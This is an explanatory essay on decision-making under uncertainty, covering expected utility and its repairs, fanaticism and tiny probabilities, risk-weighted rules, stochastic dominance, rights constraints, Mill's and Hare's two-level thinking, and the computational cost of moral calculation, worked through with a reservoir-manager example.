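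A second analysis reduces the problem if it is independent of the first. With two analyses of the gates, each with a 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. The expected loss falls back to about 0.55, and the manager can release the water. Much of this gain disappears if both teams relied on the same survey of the foundations. Ord and colleagues developed their argument to address the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies it to courts, and mentions a speaker who gave such disasters probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, figures that no human argument is reliable enough to support.

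### What the repairs can and cannot fix

The simplest repair, replacing single numbers with ranges, shows whether the verdict changes and which inputs deserve more research, but it doesn't account for effects the model leaves out. GiveWell's best guess is that the Uganda bednets do 18 times as much good per dollar as giving people cash, with a range of 7 to 27 times between the 25th and 75th percentiles. A computer can rerun the reservoir calculation many times with different losses and probabilities, but the cattle will still be missing from it. GiveWell says its own simulations have the same limitation.

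The researcher Noah Haber urged GiveWell to rank programmes by a low percentile of their range, such as the 20th, so that uncertain programmes would not rank highest by chance. GiveWell declined because it already discounts weak evidence before entering it into its model, and a low percentile would penalise the same uncertainty again. For example, one trial found that deworming children raised their adult incomes by 10%. No other study has replicated this, so GiveWell cuts the effect by 87%, to 1.3%. It applies little or no discount to the evidence for seasonal malaria drugs, because several good trials agree.

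Discounts like these counteract the optimizer's curse if they are about the right size, but GiveWell admits that it can't check most of them because nobody observes the true effects. It has also found places where it was not sceptical enough. For example, it cut its estimates of bednets' effectiveness by 59% in Chad and 14% in neighbouring Nigeria to account for mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide, based on very noisy tests. The difference between the countries was probably mostly due to chance, and it may have steered money away from Chad. Giving What We Can's *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* found that GiveWell had since improved how it handles uncertainty.

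An explicit adjustment can cover an omission only after someone has noticed it, and asking the people affected is a good way to notice more. A reservoir manager who talked to the people downstream, for example, would hear about the cattle. In a podcast recorded in December 2025, GiveWell said it expected to use about 5% of its research time to learn from people in the places where it funds programmes, partly to find out what its models were missing.

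An evaluator can add a catch-all entry for effects that nobody has thought of. If the entry is the same for every action, it doesn't change their ranking. If it differs, the evaluator needs evidence for the difference, and past results can provide some. Suppose earlier releases turned out 25% more harmful than predicted. The manager should then score release at −25 and choose to hold. But if the losses from holding were also 25% worse than predicted, holding scores −30 and release scores 5 higher. Such records don't cover effects that nobody recorded, and they offer little help with the distant future.

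A required margin is easier to use. The manager might decide to open the gates only if release leads by at least 10. This stops small errors from deciding the choice, but it favours whichever action is the default, and holding water before a storm is not obviously the cautious choice. If the error in the margin has a standard deviation of 10 and the manager has no other information, a lead of 4 means about a 66% chance that release is better. Holding anyway gives up an expected 4 units. That makes sense if the manager suspects that the table omits more harms from releasing than from holding, and the required lead should then match the size of the suspected harms.

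The remaining repair is to choose actions that one can stop or undo. The manager could open the gates a little, watch what happens downstream for an hour, and then decide about the rest. This protects against omissions that show up quickly, including ones nobody had thought of, better than any other repair does. It doesn't protect against harms that appear only after it is too late to stop, such as a gradual loss of trust. The manager also has to judge the reversibility of both actions, because released water won't come back and the decision to hold can't be undone once the storm has filled the reservoir.

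## Should the action with the highest expected utility always be chosen?

Choosing the action with the highest expected utility might be a mistake even if the evaluator has listed every outcome that matters and has accurate probabilities, a sound common scale and the right weights. Suppose one action produces 999 units of good for certain, and another has a one in a trillion (10⁻¹²) chance of producing 10¹⁵ units and otherwise produces nothing. The second action has an expected utility of 1,000, so an evaluator who maximizes expected utility will choose it, giving up the 999 units and almost certainly getting nothing.

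### A tiny chance of something enormous

Fanaticism is the view that for any sure good and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make the gamble better. Anyone who maximises expected utility and puts no upper limit on utility has to accept it. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes a donor choosing between two charities for a $2,000 donation. One would buy bednets and certainly prevent one death. The other studies how to run computers on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future, and the donation has a tiny chance of leading to infinitely many happy lives. The research has the higher expected value however small that chance is, even if the bednets would save a billion people.

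Wilkinson admits that this seems wrong but doubts our intuitions about small probabilities. Jurors, for example, are as likely to convict when a fingerprint match has a 1 in 100 chance of being false as when the chance is 1 in 1,000,000.

A better argument for fanaticism is that the alternatives are also hard to accept. In an example from *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023), you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for 10 years that works with probability 0.999, then to swap that for 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like an improvement. After 50,000 swaps, the chance that your ticket works is less than 1 in 10²¹, and you die that night. To avoid this result, you must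 either refuse one of the swaps, however large the prize, or deny that a series of improvements adds up to an improvement.

The most natural reason to refuse a swap is that utility has an upper bound, so beyond some point extra years add almost nothing. This is compatible with maximising expected utility, but it has odd results. Suppose 10¹⁰ happy years would bring you very close to the bound. You would then refuse to raise the prize for heads on a coin toss from 10¹⁰ happy years to 10⁸⁰ if doing so added one second of misery to the outcome for tails.

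Bounding utility also makes decisions depend on remote events. Suppose the utility of a world with *V* units of good is *V*/(*V* + 1,000), which never reaches 1. One action adds 10 units for certain, and another has a 1% chance of adding 10,000. If the world contains nothing else of value, the sure 10 adds 0.0099 to expected utility and the gamble adds 0.0091, so the evaluator takes the sure 10. If the ancient Egyptians had already enjoyed 10,000 units, the sure 10 adds 0.00008 and the gamble adds 0.00043, so the evaluator gambles. Whom we should help today would then depend on what archaeologists learn about how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson adds that people who reject fanaticism may know how they would rank two options if they learned more, and still not rank them that way now.

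Another way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore very small probabilities. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter, and the philosopher Bradley Monton has defended it more recently. If the evaluator ignores anything less likely than one in a million, the sure 999 ranks higher. But Beckstead and Thomas point out that whether a probability is small depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. An even chance of ten happy years includes countless slightly different ways those years could go, each less likely than one in a million, and nobody should ignore them all.

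One repair to the rule of ignoring very small chances is to set aside only extreme results, except to break ties. An outcome is extreme if the chance of doing at least that well, or at least that badly, is below the cut-off. The repaired rule still gives strange verdicts near the cut-off, where a chance of creating 10⁸⁰ good lives can rank below a very slightly higher chance of creating one. Any cut-off also misses small risks that add up. Suppose 100,000 reservoir managers each face an 11 in a million risk of a dam collapse, and all ignore it because it is below a cut-off of 1 in 10,000. On average, about one dam will collapse.

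Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, observes that most real decisions involve small changes in probability, not small probabilities. A voter might raise a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 50.0001%, and both figures are far above any cut-off for ignoring small probabilities. Resisting fanaticism here would mean preferring some sure gain to a tiny shift in probability, however much was at stake. Tarsney proves that a general requirement to do this conflicts with three modest principles: preferences should not run in a circle, a minimal form of dominance holds, and any outcome could be better or worse.

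Suppose you start with a wonderful outcome for certain, and you are always willing to move one-millionth of the probability to a bad outcome in return for one extra unit of good. After a million trades, you have the bad outcome for certain, plus a million units. If the wonderful outcome was two million units better than the bad one, you are now a million units worse off, even though you preferred to make each trade.

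Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should hold that preferences may be incomplete. You could then take the 999 units or gamble, and neither choice would be irrational. That seems the most reasonable position on such extreme gambles, though it means that at least one of the devil's swaps is not clearly an improvement.

### Games with no finite expectation

In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes *n* tosses, the game pays 2ⁿ units of utility. The chance of winning 2 is 1/2, the chance of winning 4 is 1/4, and so on, so each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility:

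½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum is infinite, so an evaluator who follows the rule would pay any finite price to play. Capping the prizes removes the problem. If the largest prize is 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, the game is worth only 41. But an evaluator who thinks there is no limit to how much good the world could contain can't appeal to such a cap.

The game is also better than any prize you could win from it. You would trade whatever you win for another turn, although that turn can only produce another finite prize. Beckstead and Thomas show that anyone who accepts fanaticism, not only someone who maximizes expected utility, can build a similar game by choosing prizes that grow quickly enough. They must then reject one of two very plausible principles about dominance. Given a few weak assumptions, fanatics must also prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small,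 to any certain finite good.

In the Pasadena game, the prizes alternate between gains and losses: 2, −2, 8/3, −4 and so on, with the same probabilities as before. Their contributions to the expected utility are

1 − ½ + ⅓ − ¼ + …

They add up to about 0.69 in this order, but reordering them can give any total. Since nothing makes one order correct, the game has no expected utility. Tarsney (2020) points out in *Exceeding Expectations* that an evaluator who compares only expectations can't even say that a version that always pays 1 more is better.

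### Caution about risk

Many people would rather have £40 than an even chance of £100 or nothing. They may still be maximising expected utility, because an extra pound can matter less the more money you have. If utility is the square root of money, the gamble has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, the same as £25 for certain. A utilitarian can be cautious about well-being in the same way, as in the square-root example about Ann and Bob.

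The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that people can also be cautious about risk itself, after they have allowed for how much each outcome matters. On her rule, which Beckstead and Thomas call the best-defended alternative to expected utility as a theory of attitudes to risk, you start with the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. With outcomes in order from worst to best,

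value = u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

where Pₖ is the probability of getting uₖ or better. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an even chance of 0 or 100 units of utility is worth 0 + 0.5² × 100 = 25 instead of 50.

For the reservoir manager, the worst outcome of holding the water is −240, with a 0.9 chance of improving on it by 240. Weighting that chance by p² makes holding worth −240 + 0.9² × 240 = −45.6, much less than the −20 for releasing. It also lowers the break-even probability of overtopping from 0.083 to 0.043. If the probability of overtopping is 0.06, a manager who maximises expected utility holds the water, while one who uses p² releases it.

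The best-known evidence that people care about risk in this way comes from two choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. In the first, option A gives you $1 million for certain, while option B gives you a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, option C gives you an 11% chance of $1 million, while option D gives you a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people choose A over B and D over C.

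If the utility of getting nothing is 0 and the utility of $1 million is 1, an expected-utility maximizer prefers A to B only if 0.89 plus 10% of the utility of $5 million is less than 1. That requires 10% of the utility of $5 million to be less than 0.11, while preferring D to C requires it to be more than 0.11. No utility for $5 million meets both conditions, so expected utility theory rules out holding both preferences, but Buchak's rule allows it. The table uses a utility of 2 for $5 million.

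| Option | Expected utility | Value with p² |
|---|---|---|
| A: $1 million for certain | 1.00 | 1.0000 |
| B: 10% $5 million, 89% $1 million | 1.09 | 0.9901 |
| C: 11% $1 million | 0.11 | 0.0121 |
| D: 10% $5 million | 0.20 | 0.0200 |

A and B share an 89% chance of $1 million, and replacing it with nothing in both gives C and D. By the independence axiom, this shared part shouldn't affect the choice. Someone who denies this may end up changing their plans. Suppose a draw first gives you an 89% chance of $1 million, whatever you choose. If you don't win, you choose between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Before the draw, a person who uses p² plans to take the million if they don't win. After not winning, they value the gamble at (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65, so they take it instead. A defender of Buchak can answer that people should make a plan and keep to it, but must then explain why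 they should follow a plan they no longer like.

Another reply is that regret makes getting nothing worse after turning down a sure million. If the evaluator includes that regret in the outcome, choosing A and D can maximise expected utility. This fits some people, but others choose A without expecting any regret, and an evaluator who describes outcomes finely enough can make almost any pair of choices consistent.

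A more practical reply is to evaluate many decisions together. Someone who uses p² prefers a sure 40 units to an even chance of 0 or 100. Over 100 independent choices of this kind, always taking the sure option gives 4,000, while always gambling gives 5,000 on average and has about a 97% chance of beating 4,000. With p² applied to the whole series, the hundred gambles are worth about 4,720, so even this cautious person prefers always gambling. Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that all but the most risk-averse people would want to maximise expected value throughout such a series, and that this supports maximising it in each decision, to the extent that the whole series should guide that decision.

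The argument works for small, frequent, independent risks. It doesn't help a manager who will decide only once whether to risk flooding a town, and it offers little support for fanaticism. Someone who took the one in a trillion gamble a million times would still have a 99.9999% chance of winning nothing. Buchak's rule doesn't rule out fanaticism either. With p², the gamble for 10¹⁵ units is worth almost nothing, but raising the prize to 10²⁷ makes it worth 1,000 again.

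### Requiring only stochastic dominance

One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every payoff level and a better chance of reaching at least one. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. Both give a 50% chance of at least $1, but only the first gives any chance of $2. Almost everyone agrees that choosing a dominated option is irrational, and people who follow Buchak's rule never do it.

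In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney proposes that rationality requires only that we avoid stochastically dominated options. An option is dominated if another gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. The proposal handles the Pasadena game well, since the version that always pays 1 more dominates the original. But it seems far too permissive, because it would let you choose a 51% chance of saving 10 lives over a 50% chance of saving 1,000. Neither option dominates, since the first gives a better chance of saving at least 10.

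Tarsney answers that people who care about the total good in the world are very unsure what that total is, apart from the effects of their own choice. Suppose an action has an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death, and the alternative is to do nothing. For any given level of total good, the action raises the total to that level if it succeeds and the rest of the world falls short by no more than two lives. It drops the total below that level if it fails and the rest of the world reaches the level with less than one life to spare. If the probabilities for the rest of the world are spread widely enough, a shortfall of up to two lives is more likely than a surplus of less than one at every level. The action then gives a better chance of reaching any given level, so it dominates doing nothing.

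The amount of uncertainty this requires depends on the gamble. Tarsney models the rest of the world's total with a Laplace distribution and assumes a 95% chance that the total lies within 500 lives of the distribution's centre. The tails of this distribution are about as thin as they can be for the argument to work. Each gamble in the table has a 50% chance of causing one death and a probability *p* of saving lives.

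| Lives saved if it succeeds | Better than nothing in expectation if *p* is above | Dominates doing nothing if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.252 |
| 2,000 | 0.00025 | 0.0030 |

Dominance requires almost the same as expected utility for the ordinary gamble, but it only requires taking the long shot if the probability is about twelve times higher than the expected-utility threshold.

In the reservoir example, neither action dominates if the manager ignores the rest of the world, because holding has a 90% chance of avoiding any loss, while releasing is certain to cause some. With a background distribution of the same shape, releasing dominates once the middle half of the distribution spans more than about 800 units. Tarsney thinks the middle half of our uncertainty about the world's total good spans the equivalent of at least a billion lives. If so, dominance alone requires the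 manager to release the water. If the probability of overtopping is 0.06 instead, dominance requires holding, even for the cautious manager who uses p² and would otherwise release.

Dominance is much less demanding when probabilities are tiny. A long shot can't dominate a sure gain if its probability is below roughly the sure gain divided by the width of that middle half. For a sure gain of 999 units and a width of a billion, this threshold is about one in a million. The evaluator may therefore either keep the 999 units or take the one-in-a-trillion gamble.

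This protection depends on the width. If the width were 10¹⁸, the gamble for 10¹⁵ units would dominate the sure 999, and refusing it would be irrational. Tarsney accepts that some gambles that look fanatical may be required, and would count this as a discovery rather than an objection to the theory. The argument also requires the background to be independent of the choice, so it doesn't cover the action's own unforeseen consequences.

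Tarsney uses the case of Methuselah, the only conscious being who will ever exist, to defend the strange idea that uncertainty about distant galaxies should affect what a reservoir manager ought to do. Methuselah can have 100 happy years for certain or a 10% chance of 1,500, and either choice seems permissible. Tarsney then adds a box that will give him or take away a random number of happy years, typically thousands. The sure option no longer guarantees him 100 happy years, and the gamble gives him a better chance of reaching any given total. The argument is convincing for Methuselah because the box and the choice affect the same life, but it is less convincing for the manager because nothing that happens in another galaxy makes up for the farmers' loss. However, a utilitarian who cares only about total welfare can't draw that distinction.

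### The surgeon and the five patients

A different kind of objection is that the action with the highest expected utility may violate someone's rights. Suppose a surgeon has five patients who will die without transplants, and a healthy sixth whose organs would save them all. If each life counts as 1, killing the sixth patient scores 5 − 1 = 4 more than doing nothing. Most people think the surgeon must not do it, just as a judge must not convict an innocent person to prevent a deadly riot. This objection applies even if the surgeon knows exactly what will happen.

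Defenders of the rule often reply that real killings have bad side effects. If the surgeon had a 5% chance of being found out, and the scandal would frighten away enough patients to cause 100 deaths, the expected loss of 5 lives would outweigh the gain of 4. This reply explains why real surgeons should not do this, but it makes the verdict depend on secrecy. With a 3% chance of discovery, the killing would score 1 more than doing nothing and become a duty. The reply also gives the wrong reason, because the patient's complaint would not be that other people might avoid hospitals.

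An evaluator can instead count the killing itself as bad, since an outcome includes the action. If a murder is 10 units worse than an accidental death, the surgeon's killing scores 5 − 1 − 10 = −6. But the evaluator then has a reason to minimise murders. If killing one patient would stop five other surgeons from each murdering someone, it would lose 11 units and prevent a loss of 55. People who believe in rights usually think that this killing is wrong too.

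The usual remedy is to let each agent rank outcomes differently. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking his own. A bystander has no reason to prefer two broken promises to one, but Abe has a special responsibility for his own promises, so he may rank the outcome in which he breaks his as worse. This gives the verdict most people want, but like weights based on special duties, it gives up a single ranking of outcomes for everyone, which is much of consequentialism's appeal. It also explains the surgeon's case badly, because the surgeon should spare the patient because of what the patient is owed, not because the surgeon ranks murders they commit as worse than murders by others.

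A similar method can relax the demand that people always do the most good. On one theory in the entry, an act is permissible unless some alternative is both better for other people and higher in total welfare, with your own welfare counted ten times. Suppose you need two tablets to relieve your pain, while two strangers in equal pain need only one each. Giving the tablets away is better for others, but keeping them produces a higher weighted total, so you may do either. The entry concedes that the factor of ten seems arbitrary.

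The third reply puts rights outside the calculation. The evaluator first rules out every action that violates a right and then picks the highest-scoring action from the rest. This respects the patient's claim directly, but it needs a rule for actions that only might violate a right. If any risk of killing an innocent person ruled out an action, nobody would be allowed to drive, and the reservoir manager would be allowed neither to release the water nor to hold it. Treating a violation as infinitely bad has the same result, because even a tiny chance of one would outweigh any finite gain or loss.

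A constraint could apply only when the probability of violating it is above some threshold. Tarsney describes two objections to this in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*. First, it is hard to see why a 27% risk should be permissible and a 28% risk forbidden. Second, risks accumulate. With a threshold of 5%, two independent actions with a 3% risk each would be permissible separately, but doing both would carry a 5.9% risk.

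Tarsney derives a threshold from stochastic dominance instead of stipulating one. Suppose you have tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Keeping a promise ranks above all other outcomes, and breaking one ranks below them. If you made no promise, going to the game is better than painting.

| Option | If you promised | If you did not |
|---|---|---|
| Paint | Best | Third |
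| Go to the game | Worst | Second |

If the probability that you promised is at least 50%, painting dominates going to the game, because it gives at least as good a chance of reaching each rank or better. Below 50%, going to the game gives a better chance of reaching at least second rank, so you may go.

This answers the objection that the threshold is arbitrary, but 50% is much too high for serious wrongs. A 40% risk of breaking a promise to help paint a house may be acceptable for the sake of a game, but a 40% risk of killing someone clearly isn't. The threshold should therefore be lower for worse violations, and perhaps higher when more lives depend on the action. But setting such a threshold requires weighing the probability and seriousness of a violation against the good the action would do, so the constraint is no longer independent of the calculation.

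## When is it better not to calculate?

An evaluator can believe that the best action is the one with the highest expected utility and still choose actions in some other way. In *What Utilitarianism Is*, Mill (1861) answered critics who said that nobody has time, before acting, to work out an action's effects on the general happiness. He replied that people have had all of human history to learn what effects different kinds of action tend to have. Sailors don't work out the astronomy of navigation at sea, because they carry an almanac with the calculations already done. Similarly, people start from familiar rules against murder, theft and lying, which Mill called secondary principles. He thought that people need to go back to the general happiness only when these rules conflict.

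### A standard and a procedure

Mill's reply depends on distinguishing a standard of rightness, which states what makes an action right, from a decision procedure, which is a way of choosing. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that critics who reject the theory because it is hard to apply confuse the two. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, notes that Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick put forward their principle as a standard, not a strict procedure.

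Sidgwick thought a utilitarian must condemn anyone who knowingly passes up the action they believe will produce the most happiness. Railton (1984) disagreed for two reasons. The person may be mistaken, so the action they chose may be the right one. And the character that does the most good over a lifetime may include a willingness to sometimes do less good than one could.

Railton uses "subjective consequentialism" for the view that people should always try to work out which available act would do the most good. A "sophisticated consequentialist" is instead committed to the standard of doing the most good and uses whatever way of deciding best meets it. Railton states this standard in terms of actual outcomes but says that his main arguments also work with expected value. In an emergency, for example, people who stop to calculate may lose the chance to take the action with the highest expected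 utility.

### Hare's two levels

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare built a theory of moral thinking around a similar distinction. In *Moral Conflicts* (1978), he says that people mostly think at an intuitive level, using fairly simple principles that their upbringing has built into their characters. The principles have to be simple because nobody could learn very complicated ones, and because a useful principle must cover many situations that differ in detail. Someone without them would be like a driver who had forgotten how to drive and had to decide from scratch, at every moment, what to do with the wheel and the brake.

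At the critical level, a person considers one case in as much detail as necessary, imagines being in the position of everyone involved, and looks for the judgement that is best for all of them together. Hare argued that this leads to the same judgements as act utilitarianism. People use critical thinking to settle conflicts between intuitive principles and to decide which principles are worth teaching.

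Hare gives the example of a father who has promised his children a picnic when an old friend arrives from Australia for the afternoon and wants to see the Oxford colleges. Critical thinking may favour showing the friend around, but a well-brought-up father will still feel uneasy about breaking his promise. Hare also imagines smuggling a woman through the Berlin Wall in his luggage and lying to the guards. He is sure he ought to lie but feels guilty anyway, and thinks he would be a worse man if he felt no guilt. He therefore objects to calling moral principles "rules of thumb", since an engineer can drop a rule of thumb without feeling uneasy.

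The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains how a principle can be worth accepting even when another would do more good if people followed it perfectly. Suppose someone faces 100 temptations to lie, where 5 of the lies would each do 10 units of good and the other 95 would each do 4 units of harm. A rule that permits only the beneficial lies scores 50 if the person never misapplies it, while a rule against all lying scores 0. But if the person would mistake 20 of the harmful lies for beneficial ones, the permissive rule scores 50 − 80 = −30, and even 13 such mistakes would make the strict rule better. The permissive rule then has higher observance utility but lower acceptance utility than the strict rule.

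The philosophers Bernard Williams and J. L. Mackie doubted that one person can think in both ways. Someone who feels that lying is wrong sees the situation differently from someone who regards that feeling as a useful device. Hare answered that a commander in battle can think about tactics, the aim of victory and the general principles of war all at once. This answer is weak because a commander may drop a principle of war as soon as it stops helping, whereas Hare wanted moral principles to be harder to drop. People who know that a rule exists to guard against misjudgment will often think they are not misjudging now. The difficulty is smaller when different people do the two kinds of thinking, as when engineers calculate a dam's operating rules in advance and the manager on duty follows them in a storm.

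### How calculating can do worse

Suppose half of all storms have a 0.1 chance of overtopping the dam and half have a 0.05 chance. Releasing the water scores −20 before either kind of storm. Holding it scores −24 before the more dangerous kind and −12 before the other.

| Way of deciding | Average score per storm |
|---|---|
| Always release | −20 |
| Always hold | −18 |
| Calculate without mistakes | −16 |
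| Calculate and get one verdict in three wrong | −18 |
| Calculate and get half the verdicts wrong | −19 |

Perfect calculation gains only 2 units per storm over always holding, so a manager who gets more than a third of the verdicts wrong would do better to stop calculating. The same is true if each calculation takes staff time worth more than 2 units.

Delay can do much more harm than the loss of staff time. Railton recommends developing a disposition to help at once in obvious emergencies because people would do worse overall without it, even though it will sometimes lead them to do something they would have rejected on reflection. Railton adds that the size of the gains and losses matters, since a few disastrous mistakes can outweigh many small successes. Deciding how long to deliberate also takes time, as does deciding how long to spend on that decision, and so on. Railton's answer to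 this old puzzle is that people form habits of giving more time to decisions that seem important or hard to predict, so they never start the regress.

Thinking about consequences can also spoil the action. A timid employee who deliberates about asking for a raise will lose the nerve to ask, and a tightrope walker shouldn't reflect on the value of concentration while on the rope, because the reflection is itself a distraction.

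Hare worried most about bias. People easily persuade themselves that a lie to escape trouble does a lot of good and little harm to anyone else, when its indirect harms are much larger. Mill replied, correctly, that every sane moral doctrine allows exceptions and so provides excuses, but a calculation with a small margin makes an excuse especially easy to find. A reservoir manager who dreads the farmers' complaints can change the verdict just by lowering the estimated probability of overtopping from 0.1 to 0.08.

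Finally, other people need to know what to expect. Mill thought that even an unintentional departure from the truth weakens the trust on which social life depends. If the farmers lose 3 units per storm because they can't tell whether they will have water, even the perfect calculator in the table falls to −19, below the manager who always holds. Most of these arguments support rules of some kind. Hooker also concludes in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* that consequentialists should prescribe a decision procedure dominated by rules.

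Railton extends the argument with the example of Juan, who spends money on an extra trip to see his wife, Linda, when she is low. Juan knows the fare would do more good if he gave it to Oxfam to build a well in a drought-stricken village, and Railton says he acts wrongly. But a Juan who could send the money would be less devoted to Linda, and perhaps more cynical and self-centred, and might do less good over his life, so Juan should keep the character that leads him to make the trip. Rule consequentialists go further and call an action right if it follows the best set of rules. Railton rejects this view because following ideal rules that other people ignore could have terrible results.

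### Can a standard guide people who don't apply it?

Williams thought consequentialism had a serious problem if it required people to stop reasoning as consequentialists in important areas of life. Railton replies by imagining a demon who punishes humanity whenever people fail to reason as Kant recommended. Consequentialists would then have good reason to become Kantians, and perhaps to erase consequentialism from human memory. The demon would make it disastrous to believe consequentialism without making the theory false.

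Critics also complain that a standard without a procedure is too vague to guide anyone. Railton answers that the standard is definite, and that we need evidence to determine which procedure best meets it. Consequentialists who recommended one procedure regardless of its results would contradict themselves.

Sepielli (2012), in *Subjective Normativity and Action Guidance*, accepts part of the complaint. People who are conscious of not knowing which action is best, as in Jackson's drug case, need a norm for acting under uncertainty. For Sepielli, what they ought to do in this sense is their best try at doing what is valuable. But people are often uncertain without being conscious of it. Few people would bet their lives that a doorknob will stay on the door, yet they turn the knob taking for granted that it will. Someone who keeps promises out of habit can likewise act without consulting any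 norm about uncertainty.

Railton's answer works when there is evidence about which procedures do well, such as the long experience Mill cites of what lying and theft do to people. Judging rules instead of single actions doesn't supply the missing evidence about the distant future.

### The cost of scoring every plan

Even an unbiased evaluator with good information may have too many plans to score. With *b* choices at each of *d* steps, there are *b*ᵈ plans. Suppose the dam's manager can set the gates to closed, half open or fully open every hour. The table assumes a computer that scores a million plans per second.

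| Choices per step | Steps | Plans | Time to score them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 0.001 seconds |
| 3 | 24 | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 3.3 days |
| 3 | 48 | 8.0 × 10²² | 2.5 billion years |

A computer a thousand times faster could plan only about six more hours ahead in the same time.

Stenseke studies how quickly such problems grow. In the simplest version, an oracle gives the evaluator the value of any action or plan in a single step, so the evaluator doesn't have to predict anything. Finding the best of *n* single actions then takes about *n* questions. Finding the best combination takes many more, because two actions that are good separately may be bad together, and their order may matter.

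| Available actions | Plans of one or two actions, ignoring order | All plans, ignoring order | All plans, counting order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 15 | 64 |
| 10 | 55 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 |
| 20 | 210 | 1,048,575 | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |

These numbers matter only if the values of a plan's parts place no limits on the value of the whole. In that case, any plan the evaluator hasn't scored might be the best. If the values of actions added up, the evaluator could score each action once and choose all those with positive values.

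Stenseke also collects what computer scientists have proved about prediction. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which events influence which others, with probabilities attached. Calculating the exact probability of an event in an arbitrary network is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Approximating the probability is also NP-hard. Planning is even harder when the agent can see only part of its surroundings. If the plan has no time limit, no program can find the best one in every such case.

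Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This assumes that the problem is well defined, that the machine must find the exact optimum even in the worst case, and that P ≠ NP, a widely believed conjecture which implies that no fast method solves every NP-hard problem. Stenseke finds similar difficulties in most of the problems posed by duty-based and virtue-based theories, so the conclusion isn't a reason to prefer rules to consequences.

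### Why hard problems can have good answers

Worst-case results concern the hardest examples of a problem, but a real decision may be small or have a structure that makes it easier. Suppose past releases matter only through how much water they leave in the reservoir. The manager can then work backwards from the last hour and find the best gate setting for each water level. With 100 levels, 3 settings and 48 hours, this takes 100 × 3 × 48 = 14,400 comparisons instead of scoring all 8 × 10²² sequences of settings, and the answer is exact apart from the rounding of the water level. If two more quantities matter, such as soil dampness and the farmers' trust, each with 100 levels, the method takes a still manageable 144 million comparisons. With ten such quantities in all, it takes about 1.4 × 10²².

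Random sampling is another way to get a good answer with little computation. If the chance of overtopping is 0.1, then 10,000 simulated storms will estimate it with a standard error of 0.003, however many variables each simulation contains. Sampling works badly for very rare events, because a one-in-a-million disaster will probably not occur in any of the 10,000 simulations. Stenseke mentions a fast method for approximating probabilities in networks that has a related limitation, since it requires leaving out conditional probabilities close to 0.

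Stenseke warns that even a guaranteed approximation may be poor. If the best plan is worth 100, a plan worth 50 might satisfy the guarantee, and the evaluator has to decide whether that is close enough. With only two actions, an approximation is close enough if its error is smaller than the margin between them. With many plans and rough scores, the evaluator also has to allow for the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the plan with the highest score to be overrated.

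### How many beings, and how far ahead?

An evaluator who can't consider everything has to choose what to leave out. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, describe this as a trade-off between breadth and depth. Breadth, *b*, is the number of individuals or groups that the evaluator treats separately, plus the number of connections between them. Depth, *H*, is how many steps ahead the evaluator follows the consequences. The cost of the calculation is

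αb + βbHᵖ

where α and β are positive constants and *p* is at least 1. With a fixed budget, greater breadth leaves less depth. If α, β and *p* are all 1 and the budget is 1,000, an evaluator with a breadth of 50 can look 19 steps ahead, and one with a breadth of 100 can look 9 steps ahead.

Interactions use up the budget quickly. Ten stakeholders who all affect one another have 45 connections, so their breadth is 55 and the evaluator can look 17 steps ahead. Twenty such stakeholders have 190 connections and a breadth of 210, so the evaluator can look only 3 steps ahead.

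Kanwal and colleagues choose this effort formula for convenience, and their "inverse scaling law", which gives the maximum depth for each breadth, follows from it by algebra. Breadth and depth would still trade off under the weaker assumption that simulating each step takes effort at least proportional to breadth, because a fixed limit on total effort would then limit breadth times depth. But an evaluator doesn't always have to simulate each step. The formula also leaves out the effort of comparing many plans, which can grow exponentially with depth.

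Their worked example is about moderating an online platform with two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links them. Sanctions reduce a user's polarisation at once but cause resentment, which then spreads. The table shows scores for two policies, and higher scores are better.

| Steps ahead | Sanction the extremists | Also sanction the connector |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
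| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector and misses the resentment that later spreads through the connector's links to everyone else. A moderator who groups the connector with the extremists makes the same mistake however far ahead they look, because they must treat the whole group alike. But three groups (extremists, connector and moderates) are enough to find the better policy, so a coarser model need not be worse if it keeps the right distinctions. Kanwal and colleagues chose the parameters, so their numbers show that such reversals are possible but aren't evidence about real platforms. Their equations are also simple enough to solve for an endless future without simulating any steps.

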